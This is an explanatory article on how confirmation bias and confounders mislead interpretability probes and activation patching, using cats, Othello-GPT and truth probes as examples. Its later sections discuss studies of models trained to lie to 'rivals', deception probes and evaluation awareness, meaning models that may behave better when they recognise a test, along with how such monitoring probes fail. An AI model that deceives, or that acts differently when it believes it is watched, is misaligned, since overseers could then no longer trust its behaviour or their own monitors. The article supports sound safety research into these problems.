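# Confirmation Bias When Probes and Activation Patching Test Expected Concepts

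## How probes and patching come to confirm an expected concept

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, and much of it looks for concepts. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model represents whether a statement is true, and try to find where and in what form. Two common methods are probing, which trains a small classifier to predict the concept from the model's internal numbers, and activation patching, which swaps some of those numbers between two runs of the model and checks whether the output changes. Either method can succeed even when the model represents something else that happened to vary with the concept in the researcher's examples. The result then seems to confirm the concept the researcher expected.

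This is an old difficulty. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained classifiers to recover syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, cataloguing the information present in networks. They warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a paper on tracing social bias to single components of a model, calls it "an established failure mode" for a result to track something other than the concept it names.

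### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called an activation. Real activations have thousands of entries, but an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses three for simplicity. In its example, a researcher gives the model many sentences about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from (0, 0, 0) to that point may be the "cat" direction.

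A direction is a vector of length one, so the researcher rescales the arrow to about (0.92, 0, 0.40). The researcher then projects an activation onto it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. An activation of (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) scores 0.63, and one of (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.13. By this measure, the sentence that produced the first activation is much more likely to be about a cat.

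Researchers can find a direction by averaging, but more often they fit a probe, which is a classifier that predicts a label from the activation. They fit it to positive examples, which have the concept, and negative examples, which lack it. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "cat" when the sum is above zero. With the weights above and a constant of −0.4, it classifies the first sentence as a cat sentence but not the second.

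Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three cat sentences score 0.63, 0.50 and 0.30, and two other sentences score 0.35 and 0.13. There are six ways to pair a cat sentence with one of the others, and the cat sentence scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is what random scoring would give on average, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

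Now suppose that all the cat sentences are set in homes, and that the negative examples are about tax law and the weather. "Cat" is the target concept, the one the researcher expects and has labelled. "Household scene" is a confounder, a property that varies with the target concept in the data. A direction for household scenes would separate these examples about as well as a direction for cats, so the probe may be detecting household scenes instead. This is a rival hypothesis, a different explanation that predicts the same result so far.

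### Patching and steering

Unlike probing, activation patching intervenes in the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding activation from the second, the contrast prompt. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries something that the difference between the two answers depends on.

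The choice of contrast prompt limits what this experiment can find. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, patching does not reveal information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, because that information stays the same when the activation changes. Patching also carries over everything that differs between the prompts together, so the answer would change whether the patched activation held the country, the particular word that names it, or the capital already looked up.

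Steering, another intervention, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Adding twice the cat direction to (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) gives (1.94, 0.9, 0.9). If the model then writes about cats instead of the weather, the direction has some influence on its output. But a direction for household scenes might also make the model mention cats occasionally, and a researcher who counts only those mentions would miss other household objects in the output, such as sofas.

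### Naming the concept before or after the search

In all these examples the researcher named the concept first. Sharkey and colleagues call this concept-based interpretability and contrast it with reverse engineering, which first divides the network into components and then tries to work out what each one does. Unsupervised discovery is a form of reverse engineering. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a large set of directions without labels, so that any one activation can be rebuilt from a few of them. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a direction is most active and proposes a name for it.

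Starting from a concept is useful because researchers usually want to know about something in particular, and labelled examples let them score the answer. Sharkey and colleagues identify two main weaknesses of probing. First, it needs carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and it can find only concepts that somebody was already looking for. Second, it detects correlations, so a probe may succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, and its success does not show that the model uses the concept. They conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, and should confirm these with causal interventions or other probing methods.

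They do allow that a merely correlated signal may be acceptable if the correlation also holds where the probe will be used. This matters for safety monitoring, where an alarm can be useful without being a correct theory of the model. The operator still has to know which correlation the alarm depends on, because otherwise they can't tell when it will stop holding.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) argue in *Probing the Probes* that researchers often scrutinise directions found by unsupervised methods but rarely question those found by supervised probes. An unsupervised direction has no name, so researchers have to study it before they can say what it represents. A supervised probe's direction is named after its label, and its users may be too confident that it captures the target concept. Tools for visualising what a direction responds to have existed for years, but researchers rarely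 apply them to supervised probes.

They base this on a reading of the literature on image classifiers and do not count how many papers made which checks. The mechanism they describe is plausible for language models too. They add that the error is hard to see because a probe that has learned a correlated feature scores well, whereas the researcher would notice the low score if the activations contained no linearly available trace of the concept. Their own experiment supports this, since probes trained without any examples of the target concept were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

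Researchers can also misinterpret a direction when they name it only after finding it. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God". On closer inspection, it could also activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to the subject. Sharkey and colleagues note that highly activating examples can suggest plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Someone who names a feature after reading ten texts already has an expectation when reading the eleventh. Supervised and unsupervised methods differ in when researchers make their interpretation and how visible it is. Supervised researchers make it before they have any results to examine.

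### The 2-4-6 task

In psychology, confirmation bias is a general term for several tendencies to favour what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a paper on the same bias in language models, separates bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. Both can occur in a probing study, because the researcher selects the sentences and later decides what a high AUROC means.

In the classic experiment on selection, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

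Six students gave the correct rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. One of the 22 tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. Wason told her that each set fitted his rule, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. The 22 tried an average of 3.68 sets before their first announcement, compared with 8.0 for the six. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first set was all or part of the rule they announced. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, their next set still fitted that rule more than half the time.

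Wason read this as a failure to try to falsify one's own ideas. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued instead that people follow a positive test strategy, examining cases where they expect the property to occur or know that it has occurred. This is often a good strategy. It fails in Wason's task because every set that increases by two also increases, so no positive test of the student's rule can get the answer "no". If the correct rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have refuted "increasing by two".

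Klayman and Ha also worked out when positive tests are the better choice. Let *p* be the share of all cases that have the property, and assume that the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Then

chance that a negative test refutes the hypothesis ÷ chance that a positive test refutes it = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If one case in ten has the property, a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative test to expose a wrong hypothesis. The most important cases to examine are those most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, and these may lie inside or outside the hypothesised set.

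Klayman and Ha also discuss an experiment that more closely resembles probing. Snyder and colleagues asked people to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert by choosing interview questions from a list. Many chose questions such as what the stranger would do to liven up a party, which introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. Klayman and Ha therefore blame nondiagnostic questions, which get the same answer whether or not the hypothesis is true, rather than positive testing itself. Asking "Are you shy?" to test for introversion is also positive testing, but it is useful because the answer helps distinguish introverts from extroverts.

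### The habit and the fault in the test

In work with probes and patching, "confirmation bias" covers two different things. The first is a researcher's habit of mind. A researcher who expects to find a cat direction thinks of sentences about cats, adds more of the same kind, stops when the score is high, and names the result after the label. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar habit in the search for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. Researchers use intuition to propose what a component does, design an experiment, revise the proposal, and repeat this until they are satisfied, but they rarely publish more than the final description. Sharkey and colleagues also say that researchers in the field have commonly conflated hypotheses with conclusions.

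The test itself can also be at fault. If every cat sentence is set in a home and no other sentence is, the labels "cat" and "household scene" agree on all the data. This is called aliasing, and fitting the probe more carefully cannot fix it, because the fitting procedure puts weight on whatever separates the labels, regardless of what the researcher expects. A colleague with no interest in cats could not tell the two concepts apart either, given the same sentences and the same AUROC.

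Aliased data and a researcher's desire to find the concept need different remedies. An open mind does not repair aliased data, although it may prompt a researcher to look for the confounder. A good test can correct a researcher who badly wants the concept to be there, provided that failures are published along with passes. Klayman and Ha cite a version of the 2-4-6 task that suggests how to get people to run such tests. Tweney and colleagues kept the task the same but labeled sets that fit the rule "DAX" and sets that broke it "MED". Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated MED as a second hypothesis and ran positive tests on that too. Naming a confounder may likewise lead researchers to test for it.

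### How much a pass is worth

Bayes's rule quantifies the fault in the test. The odds between two hypotheses after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The example below uses illustrative figures and starts from even odds between the hypotheses that the probe reads "cat" and that it reads "household scene".

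The first test uses new sentences of the same kind as the training data. A probe that detects the concept, cats, passes with probability 0.95, and a probe that detects the confounder, household scenes, passes with probability 0.90. The second test uses a crossed design, in which cats and household scenes vary independently: cats at home, cats in a barn, homes without cats, and sentences with neither. The cat probe still passes with probability 0.95, but the household probe passes with probability 0.05.

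| Test | Passes if the probe reads the concept | Passes if it reads the confounder | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of the concept after a pass | Probability of the concept after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of sentences | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Crossed design | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 95% | 5% |

The probe passed both tests, but the researcher learns almost nothing from the first about which property the probe reads. Klayman and Ha measure a test's value by the average amount its result will shift one's belief, which is 2.5 percentage points for the first test and 45 for the second.

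Repeating the first test adds very little evidence. Ten passes would raise the probability of the concept to 63%, and it would take about 55 to match a single pass of the second test. Even this calculation overstates the value of repetition, because it assumes the passes are independent. If ten datasets share a confounder, it can affect the score on all of them.

Confirmation bias can affect the same calculation by limiting which alternatives a researcher considers. A researcher who has not thought of household scenes will compare the concept only with the possibility that the probe found nothing and passed by luck, which has a probability of 0.05. Against that alternative, the first test also gives 95%. The calculation is correct, but it only compares the concept with luck. A strong prior belief makes the problem even harder to notice. Someone who was 80% sure of the concept before the first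 test should be 81% sure after it, but can easily attribute to the test confidence they already had.

In real studies nobody knows the 0.90 in advance. Researchers have to estimate it by identifying likely confounders and checking how well each would do on the test. They can also believe too strongly in a suspected confounder. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* reports such a case. Earlier work on detecting hallucinations had found a measure that picked up response length, and the researchers expected the same of their own measure. The correlational evidence for this hypothesis was overwhelming, but the hypothesis failed when they tested it with an intervention.

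## Choosing the concept and the contrasting examples

The choice of concept and examples limits what a probe score can mean. With the cats and household scenes, badly chosen examples made a wrong concept look right. A badly chosen concept can instead make a probe miss information that the model represents in a simple form. The best-known case involves a board game.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

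In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received only the list of squares played and learned to predict the next one. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty.

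Linear probes did badly, mislabelling 20.4% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer mislabelled 1.7%. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

An error of 20.4% is only slightly lower than a probe could reach without any information about colour. About 53% of the squares were empty. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether anyone has played there, which a linear probe can read easily. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would mislabel half of the other 47%, or 23.5%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls such a baseline a floor, meaning the score that simple inputs already allow, and argues that a probe has to score above it to show that the model computes anything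 beyond those inputs.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the model and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty labelled up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75.0% for their linear probe for black, white and empty. They also steered the model along the mine and yours directions, for example by pushing a square from "yours" to "mine", and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. *MetaOthello* (2026) has since found that linear probes can recover the same labels in models trained on variants of the game.

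A little algebra explains why the colour probe failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal, and white when they differ. Suppose that a linear probe can read only *m* and *t*, and answers "black" when *wm* + *vt* + *c* is above zero. To get black discs right on both players' turns, it needs

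*w* + *v* + *c* > 0 and −*w* − *v* + *c* > 0,

which add up to *c* > 0. To get white discs right, it needs

*w* − *v* + *c* < 0 and −*w* + *v* + *c* < 0,

which add up to *c* < 0. No choice of weights meets all four conditions. Colour is the "exclusive-or" of ownership and turn, meaning that it depends on whether the two match, and neither reveals it alone. A nonlinear probe can work out the match for itself. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that this is what Li and colleagues' probe had done.

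A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white could have reported that the model does not track the board at all. The model predicts moves for both players, and black's legal moves become white's if every disc changes colour, so ownership is more useful for it to compute than black and white, the natural labels for a spectator. Nanda found the better labels while patching activations and looking at single neurons, not by going through a list of candidates. He noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colours on even moves.

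Nanda also trained linear probes only on odd moves, when it is black's turn, and these were nearly perfect. On those moves every black disc is "mine", so the two labels agree completely. A researcher who had collected only those positions would have found a linear direction and wrongly concluded that it represented "black". On even moves the same probe gives reversed answers, and Nanda found that it works reasonably well there once its output is flipped.

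### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the same coincidence in truth probes. In the paper's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag equal to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigns the letters to the values on every trial, so the letter alone does not show which value it stands for.

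| Speaker | Secret bit (truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the secret bit from ally trials, where the model can be expected to answer honestly. On these trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict the prescribed answer would use the same data and algorithm and produce the same probe. The labels are aliased, as with the cats and household scenes, and the ally trials give no reason to call the result a truth probe rather than a prescribed-answer probe.

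On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which ties their AUROCs together. Suppose that two rival trials with a secret bit of 1 get probe scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a secret bit of 0 get 0.3 and 0.9. If truth is the label, the trials with a bit of 1 are the positive examples. They score higher in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25. If the prescribed answer is the label, the trials with a bit of 0 are the positive examples. They score higher in the other three pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Every pair that counts as correct for one label counts as wrong for the other, and a tie counts as half for both. On rival trials, then,

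AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

Jayabahu confirmed this to within rounding error for 751 combinations of model and layer. He points out that this only checks his code, because the equation follows from the labels.

The equation matters when a truth probe scores below 0.5 on a model that lies. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals a falsehood, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Probes he fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. The same probes score 0.994 as prescribed-answer probes, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Jayabahu then fitted probes on ally and rival trials together, with truth as the label. These scored 1.000 on the same held-out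 activations, so the final layer still held the secret bit in a linearly readable form.

Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would also give a high score on rival trials, but it would reverse the ranking on ally trials, so the mixed probe must do something else to fit both. Truth is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, just as colour was the exclusive-or of ownership and turn, so a linear probe cannot compute truth from those two alone. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the ally-fitted and mixed directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, where 1 would mean identical directions. But Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' scores on held-out ally trials, so he has not shown that one probe works for both kinds of speaker.

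Because of aliasing, a researcher who has only ally trials cannot predict how a probe will behave on new cases. In two other models in the study, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, the ally-fitted probes ranked truth correctly, with scores of 0.815 and 0.969. Even in the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, the ally-fitted probe ranked truth correctly in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

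The mixed probes reached 1.000 with about 700 training examples, roughly twice as many as the ally-fitted probes had, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from the extra data, although adding more ally trials could not have separated the labels.

A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt that the model has carried forward rather than something the model worked out or believes. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying. But the instructed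 models lied on only some of the rival trials in this version, and reward training failed in all three attempts to make a model treat allies and rivals differently.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare a concept across prompts or training stages by fitting a new probe for each condition. If the score drops, the model's activations may have changed, or fitting may have produced a different direction. When the training labels match more than one concept, very different directions can fit them equally well.

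Jayabahu tested this on Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the instruction on how to treat rivals. He fitted a truth probe on the ally trials of one version and kept it frozen for the other 14, but also refitted a probe for each of those. The frozen probe scored at least 0.875 on every version. The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which on its own could suggest that some instructions had inverted the model's representation of truth. On the version with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

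The model's behaviour does not explain this spread. Two versions of the instruction led it to lie to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe does not guarantee a better measurement, because a frozen probe tests only whether one particular direction still works, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction does. Jayabahu fitted a direction on stated bits and applied it to the inferred bits of the queue task. In a reward-trained Gemma model, its score fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before interpreting a difference as a change in the model.

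### Evaluation awareness

Aliasing also occurs in data that nobody designed to show it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than elsewhere. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for evaluation awareness with linear probes that contrast "testing" and "deployment" contexts, and compared them with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. Those comparisons address two confounders, but test prompts also tend to be recognisable in other ways. For example, many are multiple-choice questions with lettered options, which people rarely send to a chatbot.

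Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four groups of prompts. Two groups came from the usual contrast between questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and the opening messages of real chatbot conversations in the ShareGPT collection. She took casual prompts with an evaluation purpose from the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations. To get structured prompts without an evaluation purpose, she had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

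The standard probe learned from the usual contrast only, that is, benchmark questions against unaltered ShareGPT messages. The paired probe learned from all four groups, with purpose as the label. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Purpose | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
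| Evaluation | Casual | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Deployment | Casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's classifications almost always matched the format of the prompt. It classified 94.5% of the reformatted user messages as evaluation, and none of the casual test prompts. Its results were nearly the same at every layer Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31. Length does not explain these results, because she had matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formal language does not explain them either, because when she had user messages rewritten in an academic tone but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none as evaluation.

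Devbunova's table does not establish her conclusion that the paired probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer revealed the label. Format and purpose vary independently in her design, but source and purpose do not, since both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does. A probe that detected ShareGPT's subject matter, or the kinds of request its users make, could produce the same results in the right-hand column. She tested the paired probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so a probe that had learned to detect the source would also do well.

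A researcher could check this by regrouping the data and training a probe to separate benchmark questions and unaltered ShareGPT messages from MuTual lines and rewritten messages. This is a rough form of control task, in which a probe learns deliberately uninformative labels for comparison. If the activations from each group form a tight cluster, a linear probe in a space of thousands of dimensions can usually separate any two clusters from the other two. If the regrouped probe did about as well as the paired probe, the paired probe's success would show only that the groups are easy to tell apart. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), which examines probes for types of reasoning, similarly recommends reporting how accurately a probe predicts the source of each example beside how accurately it predicts the concept. If the two accuracies are equal, the probe may be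 detecting the source.

Devbunova tested both probes on new sources, using 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Both probes classified all of these evaluation prompts as deployment. She takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. We would also expect this result if the paired probe had learned to recognise MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual. Another possible explanation is that blunt harmful requests look like something a real user might send, so the model may not treat them as tests.

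The label itself is a problem because Devbunova defines context as the intent behind a prompt, but the model receives only the text. If a benchmark and a real user supplied the same sentence, no probe could distinguish the two cases. A model could instead represent whether the text contains signs of a test. The first line of a MuTual dialogue may contain no such signs, so the paired probe's 100.0% on those prompts is a reason to suspect that it used something else.

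### A probe from matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from just 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and differ only in framing, for example "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the activations for one framing from those for the other and averaged the differences to get a direction. Since both prompts in a pair have the same task and style, the direction cannot have picked up differences between datasets.

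They then tested it on 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. Random directions scored near 0.5. Their average was bound to be close to 0.5, since a direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, but their scores also varied little, which suggests that an arbitrary direction would not give the same result.

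This score is lower than Devbunova's, but in one respect it is better evidence, because the probe could not learn the sources during training. The confounding is now in the test, where Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark prompts differ from WildChat in topic, style and length. Many MASK prompts also assign the model a role, such as a supermarket manager with instructions on what to tell customers. A direction that responded to assigned roles could separate the two sets without representing evaluation. The pairs may also be confounded, because a "real user" is a person and an "AI evaluator" could be a machine.

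Some of Heidari and colleagues' results fit evaluation awareness poorly. At several layers the AUROC fell below chance, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron3-49B, the direction's scores at the last token separated the prompts only in the earliest layers. When they averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle layers gave an AUROC of about 0.3, and the sign that had worked for two other benchmarks was wrong for MASK. They say the separation is real but its sign depends on the benchmark. A direction that represented evaluation in general should keep the same sign across benchmarks.

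Steering gives them some support. In three of the four models they steered, pushing activations towards the evaluation side made the model more likely to mention being tested. The largest increase in each of the three was between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a judge's scale from 0 to 3. The direction is evidently related to testing in those models, but this does not show that testing content separated MASK from WildChat.

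### Listing confounders and building a crossed design

A researcher listing confounders can start with where each group of texts comes from, whether people or a model wrote it, and how the groups differ in topic, format, length and tone. Next come the conditions at the point where the probe reads the activations: who is speaking, what the instructions are, what answer the model is about to give, and which symbol stands for that answer. For truth probes, the list should include compliance with instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built its training data specifically to separate truth from confounders of this kind. Othello-GPT is a reason to add other descriptions of the same facts, especially ones that suit the model's task better than they suit a human observer.

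For each entry, the researcher can count how often it agrees with the target label. In balanced data with two labels, 50% agreement means that the confounder gives no information about the target, and either 100% or 0% means complete aliasing. Sometimes two behavioural rates are enough to work this out. Many deception probes learn to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive, although the researcher wants to know whether the model is lying. If the two instructions are equally common, Jayabahu shows that on the trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie,

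agreement = ½ × [(1 − rate of lying under the honest instruction) + rate of lying under the deceptive instruction].

His Llama model lied on 11.8% of these trials when told to be honest and on 68.8% when told to deceive, so the labels agreed on 78.5%. The remaining 21.5% can show which label a probe follows. If a model always obeys, the labels agree on every trial, and none can show this. To expect 25 trials on which the labels disagree, a researcher needs 500 trials at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%.

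The next step is to fill in the missing combinations. For evaluation awareness, a researcher could improve on Devbunova's design by taking questions from both MMLU and ShareGPT, writing each in benchmark and casual formats, and presenting each version with and without signs that it is a test. With all eight combinations included, source no longer predicts the label. The same model should rewrite the prompts in all eight, or the rewriting model's style will become a confounder.

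Rewriting prompts can introduce other differences, so researchers need to read the rewritten versions. At first, some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before she removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. Without this check, she would have underestimated how strongly the probe depended on format.

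Each additional two-valued property doubles the number of cells, so five confounders and a target concept need 64. It is more practical to cross the few most plausible confounders and randomise the rest, as Jayabahu did with the answer letters. Dropping half of the cells to save work is risky. Suppose a researcher keeps only the cells where casual MMLU prompts and benchmark-format ShareGPT prompts contain signs of a test, while benchmark-format MMLU prompts and casual ShareGPT prompts do not. Source and format together then determine the label, even though neither predicts it alone, and a probe can use their combination if the activations already encode it.

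The cues that mark a prompt as a test should vary as well. If every evaluation prompt mentions an "AI evaluator", a probe may learn to detect that phrase. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) links this to an old error in psychology, in which researchers treat the items they chose as if they were the whole category. In one experiment, Jayabahu trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions in four wordings and tested them on a fifth. The AUROC ranged from 0.404 to 1.000 depending on the wording and the layer. Holding out whole wordings and sources, not just individual prompts, shows whether a probe depends on a particular wording or source.

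Results from a crossed design should be reported separately for each cell. Devbunova's standard probe is right about 51% of the time if the four cells count equally. On a test set in which 95% of the prompts are benchmark-format tests or casual user messages, it would be right about 95% of the time. A single overall figure therefore depends mostly on how common the other two cells are. Jayabahu found an overall lying rate near 50% in the models that always gave rivals the same answer, which looked like occasional deception until he split it by the secret bit.

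A crossed design rules out only the confounders that researchers included in it. Adding rival trials excludes the prescribed answer as an explanation of the probe's score, but many directions may still fit the enlarged data. Researchers may also have no examples for some cells of the design. For example, a company that wants to monitor a model for lies it has not yet caught has no labelled examples of those lies, and Jayabahu's experiments do not show how to identify a truth probe without them.

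## Choosing the probe and its baselines

A probe with enough adjustable weights can fit any labels, even meaningless ones, so it can score well without detecting the concept or any confounder. Researchers therefore compare its score with baselines that measure how well the same procedure does when the concept is absent or the network is untrained.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

A linear probe divides activation space with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Three points in a plane can be labeled positive or negative in eight ways. Unless the points lie on one line, a straight line can separate the positives from the negatives in all eight cases. With any four points, at least one labeling can't be separated this way. For example, no straight line works if two opposite corners of a square are positive and the other two are negative.

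A hyperplane can split any labelling of *n* points in *d* dimensions if *n* is at most *d* + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments, such as three points on a line or four in a plane. To see why, suppose the probe must output exactly 1 for each positive example and −1 for each negative one. Each example gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, which are the *d* weights and the constant. Since there are no more equations than unknowns and no accidental alignments, a solution exists for every choice of labels.

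Suppose a researcher has 200 labelled sentences and activations with 4,096 entries. A linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 sentences, so it can fit all 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) ways to label these 200. It would reach 100% accuracy on them even if the researcher had tossed a coin for each label.

A linear probe can still fit random labels even with a few thousand more sentences. Cover's theorem, discussed in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026), gives the probability that a hyperplane can fit such labels. In 4,096 dimensions, this probability is about 98% for 8,000 points, 50% for 8,194, and below 0.1% for 8,500.

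Real activations may not be in general position, because they often lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Even so, *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier fitted the training set without error in 152 of 168 cases, covering six datasets at 28 layers each. The labels were real, so the activations may well have contained the concepts, but training accuracy cannot show whether they did.

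Researchers test probes on held-out examples, which played no part in training, because a probe can fit its training data without learning a pattern that generalizes. A probe that has fitted random coin tosses, for example, will get only about half of new tosses right. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 nonlinear probes had the correct answer among their top ten guesses for at least 95% of the training examples. Of these, 165 did so for at least half of the test examples and the other 426 for less than 10%, so relying on training accuracy alone would have produced 426 false discoveries.

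A low held-out score is harder to interpret, because the probe may have had too little data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), where activations have 5,376 entries, the score on one control rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852, and reached 0.886 with still more data. A researcher who had stopped at 218 examples might have concluded that the activations held little of the information.

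A probe may get a high held-out score because it has memorised something that recurs in the test set, such as particular words, names or sentence templates. It may also be relying on a confounder, which will predict the label just as well in new examples of the same kind.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a probe on a second, meaningless task to measure how much it could gain by memorising words. Their probes used 45 tags to label each word's part of speech from the vector computed by ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence.

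For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. No grammatical knowledge helps with such labels. A probe can learn them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag, and this also works on the test set, because most of the words there have occurred in training. Hewitt and Liang then defined

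selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
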